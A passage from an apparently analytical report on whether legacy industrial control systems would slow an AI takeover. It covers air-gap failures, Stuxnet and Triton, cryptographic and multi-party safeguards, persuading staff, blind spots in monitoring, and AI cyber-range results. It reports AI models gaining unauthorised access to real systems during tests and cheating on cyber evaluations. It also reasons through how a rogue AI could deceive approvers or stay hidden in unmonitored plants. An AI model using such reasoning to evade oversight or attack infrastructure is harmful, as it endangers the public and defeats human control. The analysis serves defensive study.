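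If "hundreds" means 300 and the department had chosen the sites at random, the true share of isolated sites was probably below about 1%, because a larger share would very likely have produced at least one. But the sites were not chosen at random, and a company with a large business network has more reason to want such an assessment than a village sewage works that one person runs from a wall panel. McGurk's sample was unlikely to include the Minnesota operator who deliberately kept connected technology out of his wastewater system. McGurk also counted links to a company's own offices, which an intruder could use only after getting into those offices.

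More recent figures are lower but measure different things. ASIS reports that 53% of the organisations Dragos worked with in 2022 had external connections to their control systems. In its 2026 review, Dragos found poor separation between office and control networks in 81% of its assessments. Poor separation can mean a badly configured firewall, so the second figure isn't a count of missing air gaps. Dragos also sells security products and works mainly for companies that can afford them, so its figures again leave out the smallest sites.

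None of these figures gives the share of sites *believed* to be isolated that really are, which matters most for the brake claim. To measure it, someone would have to inspect a random sample of plants that report having an air gap and look for connections. The closest evidence is ISA's observation that assessments typically find unauthorised connections in air-gapped networks. Engineers set up mobile hotspots and similar workarounds because they need remote access to do their work and their employer has refused it. ISA gives no count, so "typically" could mean most networks or just enough of them for the finding to be familiar.

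There are other reasons to doubt an owner who says a system is isolated. In Christopher's survey, 31% of respondents had no formal central inventory of the remote access points to their control systems, or no inventory at all. An organisation that has never listed its connections can't be sure that it has none. Even a careful list may be incomplete. NCSC notes that an unsecured radio link inside a plant is part of the network's edge but may be missing from the network diagram. A plant that was isolated when someone last checked may also have been connected since, because owners keep adding connections to old equipment.

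Specialists can also fail to isolate systems they meant to isolate. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents from cybersecurity tests of its Claude models. The models were supposed to be working in a simulation, and each was told it had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

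Anthropic's error about the tests' isolation was also hard to trace afterwards. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have had internet access, and disclosed three incidents in July. That search missed another set of tests that had also been connected, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering records for an outside investigator. One of those tests contained the fourth incident, from January.

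The four incidents involved test environments on rented computers, not industrial plants, so they do not show how many plants have the same problem. They do show that people can assume for months that a system is isolated without anyone checking. All four tests came from the same outside partner, and control systems have a similar weakness, because one contractor may set up the networks of many plants. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. If so, they are a reason to distrust unchecked isolation, but they also suggest that isolation is effective when it works as intended.

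### Stuxnet

A real air gap can fail too. The standard example is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin fast to concentrate the form of uranium needed for reactor fuel and, at higher concentrations, bombs.

Journalists and security researchers widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, although neither government has acknowledged it. Development began around 2005 or 2006, and the best-documented damage came in late 2009 and early 2010. The attackers knew the plant's equipment in great detail and reportedly tested the malware on centrifuges of the same type. Outside analysts estimate that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. A security company in Belarus identified the malware in June 2010, after the damage.

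The Natanz attack clearly supports the blind-spot claim. Natanz was among the most closely guarded industrial sites in the world, and its air gap did not keep the attackers out. The plant's staff could see centrifuges failing, but a company abroad was the first to publicly identify the cause. A small utility with one technician therefore has no reason to consider its own air gap impassable.

The attack on Natanz supports the brake claim because it took great effort and had a limited effect. Two governments, if the attribution is right, spent years on it, using intelligence services, engineers and suitable test machines, and damaged about a ninth of the plant's centrifuges. Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium. Estimates of the delay to its programme go up to about two years, and some analysts doubt that there was much delay. On the three levels of physical power, the attackers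 achieved some steering, since the machines did what they wanted for a time, but they used it to cause disruption and never ran the plant. An AI system trying to obtain enriched uranium would have needed the plant to work, which is much harder to arrange from outside.

We can't estimate from Stuxnet how often air gaps work in general. We know about it because it succeeded and then became public, whereas a failed attempt to get into an isolated plant might have left no trace. A very capable AI system might also need less money and time for such an attack, since much of what Stuxnet required went on expert work, but it would still need a person or object to enter the site.

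### Safeguards built on physical and mathematical limits

Some defences do not require the defender to be cleverer than the attacker. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, an article about their RAND paper, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose designing security around limits that even an artificial superintelligence could not overcome. They look for these limits in computational complexity, information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world. They hypothesise that such safeguards are feasible, but do not claim that any defence would be perfect.

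Vermeer and Heitzenrater take their method from ordinary security engineering. A *primitive* is a building block that rests on physics or mathematics. *Protocols* define how primitives work together, and *practices* add the rules that keep a protocol usable by people. A *threat model* describes exactly what the attacker can do. They want to treat a superintelligence as one more threat model, with extraordinary abilities and some fixed limits.

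In one thought experiment, two people, Alice and Bob, exchange a message while an AI adversary called AIvan tries to intercept it. As AIvan gains abilities, from finding stored keys up to inventing new physics, the defenders successively move the keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, which is the clearest example of a limit that intelligence can't remove.

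A one-time pad is a secret key made of random letters, as long as the message itself and used only once. The sender adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, counting A as 0 and going back to A after Z. Suppose AIvan intercepts QXJF. The message was OPEN if the key was CIFS, but SHUT if the key was YQPM. Both keys are equally likely, and every other four-letter word also has a key that fits, so AIvan can learn nothing except the length of the message, even with more computing power.

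A waterworks needs authenticity more than secrecy, because an attacker who can turn off a pump is far more dangerous than one who only knows that it is on. Mathematics offers a similar guarantee for authenticity. Sender and receiver can share a random key that they use once to compute a short check value for a command. With a suitable method and a 40-bit check value, a forger without the key has about one chance in a trillion of getting a false command accepted on each attempt, however intelligent it is.

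Many old controllers can't run such checks, but an owner could put a newer device in front of them. The NCSC similarly recommends placing up-to-date, hardened equipment between obsolete devices and external systems.

People have already defeated several of these safeguards. Stuxnet got past an air gap, and radio shielding and encryption both fail if someone talks an employee into opening the door or handing over the key. These failures are only a partial objection to Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who aim to make an attack slower and more expensive and to improve the chance of detecting it. The air gap Stuxnet crossed did slow the attackers, who needed years of costly preparation. But the full RAND report also makes a stronger suggestion, that many of the safeguards now used against people might keep out an AI agent of any intelligence. The failures do count against that suggestion, because safeguards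 that human attackers have beaten can't be assumed to hold against something more capable.

Timing is a harder problem. Owners would have to choose safeguards, install them and test them repeatedly, which could take years, and AI systems might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in less time. The article says its layers would give defenders "breathing room to observe, respond, and adapt", but this is time gained during an attack, and the article doesn't say what to do if the layers are not in place when the attack begins. Existing air gaps and handwheels have an advantage here because nobody has to install them.

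Scale is another difficulty, because protecting one message between two people is much easier than protecting every water plant, chemical works, vehicle fleet and weapons store that an AI system could use to threaten a population. If killing 1% of people could frighten the rest into surrender, a few unprotected systems might be enough for the AI to succeed. Vermeer and Heitzenrater do not address this, and their example can't settle it. They also don't explain who would pay for this protection while many governments and companies doubt that it is necessary. AIvan can invent new physics but only uses it to read the message, whereas a new kind of weapon would not have to get past the encryption.

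These objections apply mainly to the hope of stopping a takeover everywhere. Protecting particular systems at the point where an AI would do harm is still attractive, because it works the same way against a rogue AI, a hostile government or a criminal with a downloaded model. Safety measures inside the AI don't have that advantage, since someone who holds a copy of the model may be able to remove them. For a single pumping station, I find it quite plausible that physical and mathematical limits can make intrusion slow and noticeable.

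### Persuading the staff

Every safeguard above needs people to carry keys, approve changes or let visitors in, and an AI system could try to persuade them. Human attackers already try this. Dragos describes a group that poses as recruiters on LinkedIn to approach people who work in industrial operations, in campaigns that last several years.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels", meaning routes that bypass a security protocol instead of breaking it. They argue that persuasion "is not assured". A person may refuse, hesitate or mention the odd request to a colleague, so each attempt risks discovery. In a well-known informal experiment, Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI system and tried to talk another person, the gatekeeper, into releasing it. He often succeeded, but some gatekeepers held firm. This is some evidence that persuasion by a human of ordinary skill at the game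 is already a serious threat to a lone guard, though an unreliable one.

As a remedy, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose requiring several people to act together. In multi-party authorisation, a change goes ahead only if each of them approves it. A shared-secret scheme splits a key among, say, five people so that any three can rebuild it but any two learn nothing about it. One version hides the key as the point where a parabola crosses an axis and gives each person another point on the curve. Three people can combine their points to work out the parabola and find the key, but with only two points, every crossing is still possible.

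How much this helps depends on whether the people fail separately. Suppose three people must approve a change to a plant's safety limits, and a skilled deception fools each of them 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now add a 5% chance of a single deception that fools all three at once, such as a forged instruction from their manager or a false reading on a screen they share. The total becomes:

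0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, or about 5.1%

The shared deception makes failure about fifty times as likely, and adding a fourth approver hardly helps. If the only mistakes were independent ones, a fourth approver would cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.01%, but with the shared deception the risk only falls from 5.1% to 5.0%. Keeping three approvers and reducing the chance of a shared deception from 5% to 0.5% lowers the risk to about 0.6%.

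These success rates also affect how many chances a plant has to detect an attacker. With independent approvers, the attacker should expect about 999 failed attempts for each success, and it is hard to imagine a plant overlooking them all. With the shared deception, it should expect about 19. Those failures still give the plant many chances to catch the attacker if staff who refuse a strange request also report it and somebody compares the reports.

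These percentages are invented, and no one knows how often a very persuasive AI system would fool a trained operator. They also leave out people who help knowingly, because of a bribe, a threat or agreement with the system's aims. But the calculation does show that a plant should put its effort into making approvals independent. Three people who approve a change after reading the same email on the same network provide little more protection than one. Their approvals are more independent if one of them phones the manager on a number already on file and another walks out to the tower and reads the gauge.

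## Specialist knowledge as an obstacle, and how AI systems perform in industrial tests

An AI system that had crossed an air gap, or persuaded staff to give it access, would still have to know how to operate the controls. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, writes that the expertise and effort OT demanded often discouraged hackers from targeting it. The security experts he interviewed think AI is now lowering that barrier dramatically. The brake claim depends on how much of the barrier remains, because its third premise includes the idea that few people know how to command an old plant well.

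The need for specialist knowledge is a weaker barrier than physical or mathematical ones. A one-time pad is secure however skilled the attacker is, but obscurity protects a plant only until someone learns how it works. Cryptographers have distrusted obscurity since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained its design. The designers of most older control systems did not have to consider attackers.

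### What an intruder has to know

An intruder who can already exchange messages with the PLC at a town's water tower may still not know what the values in them mean. Many controllers still use Modbus, a protocol from 1979 whose messages carry little more than addresses and numbers. The intruder might learn that address 17 holds the value 2,048 on a scale from 0 to 4,095, about half of the full range. That would mean five metres of water if address 17 is a level sensor with a range of ten metres, a pressure of eight bar if it is a gauge that goes up to 16 bar, or a half-open valve if it is a valve position. Nothing in the message shows which reading is right. Whoever set up the site chose what address 17 would mean, and either recorded it in a spreadsheet or a comment in the program, or didn't record it at all.

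Some manufacturers also use unpublished protocols, so an outsider has to work out the format of the messages before working out what they mean.

An intruder must then learn the process itself. An operator might know that the water level drops fastest at about seven in the morning, that a change at the pump takes several minutes to show up at the far end of the main, and that the second pump shakes at full speed. None of this is about computers, so an expert hacker may not know it. An engineer who understood pumps in general would still have to learn about this one. Every site has its own pipes, set points and quirks, so an intruder who has mastered one waterworks has to do much of the work again at the next.

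Stopping the pump takes very little of this knowledge, but controlling how it runs takes most of it. Keeping the town supplied for years also takes what the operators have learned but never written down.

Age is a poor guide to how obscure a piece of equipment is. Equipment is obscure when it is rare or its documentation has been lost. Both become more common with age, but a popular old controller may still be easier to learn about than one released last year. A controller that sold in large numbers in the 1990s has manuals, training courses and thirty years of forum posts about it, and much of that material has probably ended up in the training data of AI models. A one-off control panel from a local firm that has since closed may have no documentation at all.

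### Ukraine in 2016 and Triton in 2017

*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a brief by Dakota Cary and Daniel Cebul, warned that machine learning might let attackers mount more effective and destructive attacks on industrial control systems. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published it in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release. At the time, only a handful of known operations had caused physical damage through control systems or come close to it, and the best-known attempts after Stuxnet had gone badly for the attackers.

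On 17 December 2016, attackers cut the power at a transmission substation near Kyiv. The US government has since attributed the operation to Russian military intelligence. The malware could issue commands in several protocols used by grid equipment, which took considerable specialist skill to build. The city lost about a fifth of its supply for roughly an hour, a smaller blackout than the one hackers had caused in Ukraine a year earlier. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had intended to do much more damage. Another part of the malware seems to have been designed to disable relays that protect equipment from dangerous currents, so that restoring the power could have caused lasting damage, but the attackers had made mistakes in that part and it did not work.

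Triton, the malware in the other case, reached the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. Disabling that system unnoticed would remove the plant's last automatic defence. In August some of the safety controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, and the investigation uncovered the malware. FireEye, a security company that worked on the case, judged with moderate confidence that the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage. They had reportedly been in the petrochemical company's office network since 2014. The US Treasury later attributed the malware to a Russian government research institute.

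In both cases the attackers had money, years of experience and working access to the controls, but they achieved only disruption. This is good evidence for the brake claim as it applies to steering. Triton also supports the blind-spot claim, because the same plant had shut down once before, in June, and staff had blamed an ordinary fault, which gave the attackers a second try.

These are only two cases, though, and analysts inferred the attackers' intentions in both from code and circumstances. The attackers in Kyiv may have wanted a demonstration, in which case they largely succeeded. Successful operations might also be missing from the record if the owners blamed the damage on worn-out machinery.

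Newer cases also suggest that attackers are held back by a lack of specialist knowledge. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) covers a roundup by the security company Kaspersky of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary phishing, backdoors and ransomware. The handful that reached the machinery differed mainly in whether the attacker understood it well enough to break it. A plant's peculiarities can slow repairs as well as attacks. In one case, an intruder destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, partly because the replacement compressors did not match the originals and everything around them needed reworking.

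### The Cooling Tower range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has directly measured whether AI can do without human specialists. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

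In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, failed to finish the Cooling Tower range. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the range's IT sections, so the result was little evidence either way about its skill with OT. The same model completed the company-network range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of its 32 steps. The institute estimated that people would need 20 hours for that whole attack.

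A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a version of the same model saved later in its development had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the Cooling Tower result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The post does not report where the other seven Cooling Tower attempts ended, so it is unclear whether the office computers or the industrial controls stopped the model.

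No later title on the AI Security Institute's blog mentions another Cooling Tower result. The 3 in 10 figure comes from a model that several newer ones have overtaken, so it probably underestimates what the best models can do in late 2026.

It may have been low even for Mythos Preview. The institute found that performance on its ranges rises log-linearly with the computing a model uses during the attack, so multiplying the budget by a given factor adds about the same amount of progress each time. For example, if going from one million to ten million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) added four steps, going from ten million to a hundred million would add about four more. The institute saw no plateau. Persistence can therefore make up for some lack of skill, but each further gain takes much more computing than the last.

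The institute also estimates the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete unaided, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The tasks involve finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so the trend covers the hacking part of an industrial attack but not the part that requires knowledge of physical equipment such as pumps.

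Both ranges were small and had no active defenders, the model started with access to the network, and it lost nothing by setting off an alarm. A short calculation shows how much this last condition can matter. Let *s* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and *d* the chance that staff notice a failed attempt and shut the attacker out for good. The attacker either succeeds straight away or fails unnoticed and tries again from the same position, so its overall chance of success, *P*, satisfies

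P = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)P

which gives

P = s / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − d))

If *s* is 30%, as in the Cooling Tower result, an unmonitored attacker will eventually succeed. If staff notice half of the failures, its chance of success falls to 46%, and if they notice all of them, it falls to 30%. The effect is much smaller for a better attacker. If *s* is 90%, noticing half of the failures only lowers the chance to 95%.

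So a plant that relies on catching clumsy attempts loses this protection as attackers become more skilled. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that staff never catch an attack that is going well. A security team that could interrupt a competent intruder halfway would do better, but neither range tested that.

### Planning an attack and moving equipment

Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested the planning stage separately. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports nearly 17,000 tests on ten AI models, including 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan for attacking an industrial system. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded only 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, the best foreign one succeeded 36.2% of the time and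 the best American one 5.2%. Frenos did not name any of the models.

If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model had 252, which is too many for luck to explain a gap between 90% and 32%. The models may differ in skill, or some may have refused to plan attacks. Sabin does not report how many failures were refusals. A refusal is not evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, and it gives little reassurance about a takeover scenario, where the AI system would be pursuing its own aims.

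More important for the claim that specialist knowledge is an obstacle, the models received information about their targets. Frenos tested whether they could combine facts about a plant into a workable plan, and the best of them clearly could, but they did not have to find those facts themselves. Nobody carried out the plans either, so a plan that counted as a success might still have failed in practice, for example because a valve stuck. However, Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, said that the setup guiding the models was relatively simple and that a better one could have given them a greater advantage.

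The open-weight score matters because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applies to industrial planning, downloadable models could match Frenos's top three during 2027. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that hackers are already using AI for parts of this work.

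Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, had AI models carry out attacks rather than only plan them. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios in the company's isolated OT laboratory. Starting from a compromise at the outer edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They navigated systems they had not seen before, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes.

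Of all the published tests, this one is the strongest evidence against the claim that needing specialist knowledge slows AI systems down, because unfamiliarity should have slowed these models. Their speed is also a problem for defenders. If a small utility's only on-call technician lived half an hour away, an intruder that fast could reach the controls before he arrived, even if an alarm went off immediately.

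Still, eight scenarios in one laboratory cannot represent the variety of working plants. Engineers select, set up and maintain a laboratory's equipment, so they probably know it much better than anyone knows a 1988 panel that three owners have modified. Controlling a process is also harder than moving equipment. A motor that starts on command shows that the command got through, but not that the sender could keep the level in a tower between six and eight metres through a hot week.

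### A controller permanently disabled

In a smaller experiment in September 2026, researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt a known attack from one model of PLC to another. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the work eventually disabled the device permanently. An anonymous commentary, *Claude Can Port Exploits* (claudenews, 2026), reports that the work took eight hours, cost more than $500 and needed a lot of human steering. It adds that a skilled researcher could probably have done the job faster and more safely without AI.

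The dead controller would be a success for an intruder who only wanted to stop a pump, but one who wanted to run it would have destroyed the means of doing so and given the staff a reason to investigate. As in Ukraine and Saudi Arabia, the attempt to take control ended in something closer to disruption.

This is a particular problem for an AI system facing equipment with no documentation, which it would have to learn about by trial and error. Suppose, for illustration, that each experiment on a live controller had a 5% chance of disabling it. The chance that it still worked after 20 experiments would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Sabin also notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service.

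An intruder could instead practise on a duplicate, as the makers of Stuxnet reportedly did. A controller still in production can be bought new, but a model discontinued in 1999 would have to be found second-hand. Even then, the intruder would not have the pump and pipes connected to it, or the town they serve. Simulation removes the need to buy equipment, but building one requires knowing how the real equipment behaves.

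The experiment is also a poor guide to the future, since it used one assistant on one pair of devices. The $500 cost is the figure most likely to mislead, because it is high for something an expert could do faster but very low for an organisation, or an AI system, that has no such expert. The commentary makes a similar point about scale, since later targets could become cheaper to attack once the attacker had understood the first.

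### Zero Energy and the company network

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results from a much harder range, called "Zero Energy". *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as an enterprise network, the kind a company uses for office work. It is not a power station, despite its name. Designers had reviewed the network's security and had not planted any way in, so the models had to find their own.

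OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test range in all 12 attempts without human help. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). If the true success rate were 78%, twelve successes in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, so the rate under these conditions is probably higher. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the same range. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

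Three conditions favoured the model: no security team was watching, a setup mistake gave it a head start, and the institute had switched off its safeguards against cyber misuse. Thesis9 rightly points out that the result is therefore not evidence that a member of the public could break into a real company with the released version. The lack of a security team matters in a takeover scenario too, but the disabled safeguards matter less, because an AI system working against its developers would not be relying on their permission.

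Zero Energy did not test industrial skill, but it is relevant to industrial attacks for two reasons. First, the IT sections of Cooling Tower stopped Mythos Preview in April, and models are now much better at that kind of network. Second, company networks hold much of the missing plant knowledge. Office computers tend to contain the drawings, the spreadsheet that explains address 17, the maintenance records and often a copy of the historian's past readings. An AI system that took over the company network could read these files before sending any commands to the plant.

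Well-hardened targets remain difficult for AI models. Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of these models, tried GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. The company's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. The test was not specific to industrial systems, and few waterworks would belong in the Elite category.

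Models can also inflate their test scores by cheating. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute said it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that succeeds by exploiting a quirk of the test has shown ingenuity, but a real plant may not have the same quirk.

### Which part of the obstacle remains

| Test | Planning | Access | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
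| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Yes | From a foothold already inside | Simulated |
| Forescout, September 2026 | With human steering | To one device | Device permanently disabled |
| Frenos, October 2026 | Yes, with target information supplied | Not tested | None |
| Booz Allen, October 2026 | Yes | From the edge of the network to the controls | Laboratory equipment moved |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | Yes | To a company network only | None |

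A lack of general expertise is mostly no longer an obstacle. The best models know industrial protocols and how control systems fit together, and they can turn a description of a plant into an attack plan. Human attackers without these skills used to need one of the few specialists who had them. When the goal is disruption, a mistake may help the attacker as much as a success would, so the difficulty of the subject is no longer a strong reason to think that legacy infrastructure would slow an AI takeover.

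Knowledge of the particular site is harder to judge as an obstacle, because the tests either supplied it or took place in laboratories where it was probably easy to get. At a well-run modern plant, most of it is in files, but at a pumping station where one operator has worked for thirty years, some of it is only in his head. That is a real obstacle, though an AI system might get round it by phoning him and asking, since many people like talking about their work.

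Past sensor readings can replace some of an operator's knowledge of a plant. Since 2018 Google has let an AI system directly adjust the cooling in some of its data centres, with human operators ready to take over. Its developers had trained an earlier version on past readings from thousands of sensors. They had the owner's help and excellent data, so an intruder should not expect the same result, but learning how a plant behaves from its records is a common use of machine learning.

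Such records show how the plant behaved while its operators kept it within normal limits, and contain little about what happens outside them. That gap matters more to an attacker planning precise damage, who needs to know about abnormal states, than to an AI system trying to keep the town's water flowing, which would mainly need to know about normal ones. As far as knowledge goes, running a well-instrumented plant might therefore be easier than wrecking it in a controlled way, the reverse of what the three levels of physical power suggest. The AI system would still need a way to carry out physical repairs.

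Where no records exist, an AI system has to observe the plant directly. Fast reasoning doesn't help much with this, because the tower still takes hours to fill and the system needs a full summer of observation to learn the summer demand.

The variety of sites used to make it harder to attack many of them, because each new plant took up the time of scarce experts. An AI system can run many copies of itself, so with enough computing power, a thousand copies could study a thousand plants at once. Its mistakes would also add up. If each plant needs ten decisions a day and the system gets 99.9% of them right, it would make one mistake about every hundred days at a single plant, but ten a day across a thousand plants. Human operators also make mistakes, but they are on site and can step in by hand, for example by closing a valve.

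None of the five tests asked a model to run a process for months, and none used a plant where the documents were missing and experienced operators were watching the gauges. A test with those conditions would examine the part of the brake claim that could still be right. It would also have to vary how closely the operators watched the control equipment, because an AI system that needs months to learn a plant has to go unnoticed during that time.

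## Old equipment that nobody monitors

An intruder who needs months to learn how a plant runs has to stay unnoticed the whole time. At many plants this would not be hard, because the operators watch the process but nobody checks the control equipment. The fourth premise of the blind-spot claim depends on this lack of monitoring. However, an intruder could spend a year unnoticed inside a controller without learning enough to do much with it.

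### Why old plant is hard to watch

Office security teams usually install a program on each computer that reports suspicious activity. An old PLC lacks the spare computing power to run one. *Iran-Linked Hackers Are Targeting America's Water Systems* (2026), an article in the partisan outlet RedState, reports that the US Government Accountability Office found this problem in waterworks, along with staff shortages.

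Even old controllers that log events may keep only a very short log. If a controller has room for 200 events and records 40 a day, it overwrites each entry after five days. An engineer who visits once a month would find no trace in the log of an intruder who came and went in the first three weeks.

A plant's staff also can't monitor equipment they have forgotten about. In an office, the security team can find forgotten devices by scanning the network, which means sending a message to every address and seeing which devices reply. On an old control network, a scan can do damage because the designers didn't build the devices to handle unexpected messages. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, described two such accidents in a 2005 guide. One scan made a nine-foot robot arm swing half a turn, though the person in the room was out of its reach. Another froze the control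 system of a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers.

A safer method is to copy the traffic already passing through the network and study the copy. This works fairly well in old plants because their traffic is much more regular than an office's. A supervisory system may poll the same six pumping stations every ten seconds for years, so a message from a new address stands out. Old equipment can therefore be monitored, though not with the usual tools. This method still misses any link that bypasses the listening point, such as a cellular modem at a distant pumping station, and someone has to read the alerts.

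Small utilities rarely have that person. Cavendish, Vermont, has two water and wastewater operators, and one of them, Chris Hughes, told McLaughlin it was scary to be "the only door" between Iranian hackers and the town's water. If Hughes had a monitoring system that raised three false alerts a week, and a real intrusion happened once in ten years, he would have to investigate about 1,560 false alerts for every real one. He would probably stop checking alerts long before the real one came.

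Sharing the monitoring between towns would help. A centre that watched 1,000 such towns would get the same proportion of false alerts, but its staff would also see about two real intrusions a week, often enough to learn to recognise them. McLaughlin reports that volunteers from the hacking conference DEF CON and their partners are setting up a Water Watch Center to support small utilities, and are working with Vanderbilt University to train AI agents to defend water controls in real time. State officials told her they still have a lot of work to do before they can see what is happening in local systems.

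### Monitoring coverage and time to detection

Nobody has measured what share of the world's control equipment has security monitoring. The available figures come from surveys and from the clients of security companies. In Christopher's survey, only about 13% of respondents said they could see every stage of an attack on their control systems. Dragos's 2026 review put the average time to find and contain ransomware in industrial networks at 42 days, and at five days for organisations with thorough monitoring.

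These figures probably make the industry's monitoring look better than it is. People who answer security surveys tend to work in security, and Dragos's clients can afford to hire a security firm, so neither sample is likely to include a waterworks with two operators.

Detection times also have a more basic flaw, because they leave out every intrusion that nobody has detected. Nearly half of the incidents in Christopher's survey were detected within 24 hours, but the share of all intrusions detected that quickly could be lower. If intruders entered ten plants, and five of the owners noticed on the first day while the other five never did, a survey of all ten owners would show that every known incident was detected within a day.

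### The water attacks of July 2026

The attackers who shut down the plant in Braham, Minnesota, hit many other places that week. According to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water-sector systems that attackers targeted in July, in at least 12 states. The number of utilities may be lower than the headline suggests, because one utility can own several systems.

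The effects varied. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), issued with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on 30 July, lists loss of monitoring and control, loss of water pressure, and flooding. Clayton County, near Atlanta, briefly told residents to boil their water after a pumping station failed overnight. DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* reports that the township could not monitor its water and sewer systems remotely, though both kept working. Officials found no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University.

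CISA said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, which is hard to reconcile with flooding unless "significant" refers to effects on a whole state or the country. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, saw the attacks as more serious, telling McLaughlin that he couldn't recall so many targets being hit at once with effects on operations. Their assessments differ partly because of scale, since a two-hour pump outage that is an emergency in a small town wouldn't show up in national statistics.

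The same campaign may have included an attack on a British power plant. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) cites a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers had broken into the plant and prompted a four-day shutdown, which did not affect the country's wider supply. An expert at the security company Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. Nobody has said publicly what type of plant it was or which devices the hackers reached.

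Nearly all of this is disruption. The exception is one organisation's report to the FBI that controller programs had been altered at several sites, which may have been a step towards steering. The FBI did not say what the new programs would have done. The organisation discovered the changes because somebody noticed that the programs were not what they should have been, and many small utilities never check for this.

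The July attacks are good evidence that many controllers are exposed and poorly protected. They are weaker evidence that an intruder could stay hidden, because the attackers locked operators out of their equipment and the operators soon noticed. Even so, the FBI and EPA told utilities to check backups for malicious programs before restoring them. That advice makes sense only if some intruders might have had access before the day of the attack.

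The two agencies also noticed that outside firms had set up similar networks for several victims, and warned that attackers could repeat a successful attack across many of those firms' customers. This weakens the brake claim where it depends on every old plant being different, because towns with different pumps and pipes may still have similar connections to the outside world.

Owners can remove this kind of exposure quickly once they know about it. In October 2024 Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, found that outsiders could reach nearly 400 operator screens at US water facilities. It told the EPA and the maker of the screens' software, and by May 2025 fewer than 6% were still reachable. The July attacks show that other equipment remained exposed, or became exposed later.

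### AI-assisted attackers in August and December

On 19 August 2026 the US National Security Agency, joined by CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the EPA, warned that hackers were using AI to prepare attacks on a widely used family of programmable logic controllers (PLCs). The advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, 2026), lists the sectors the hackers had targeted most as critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

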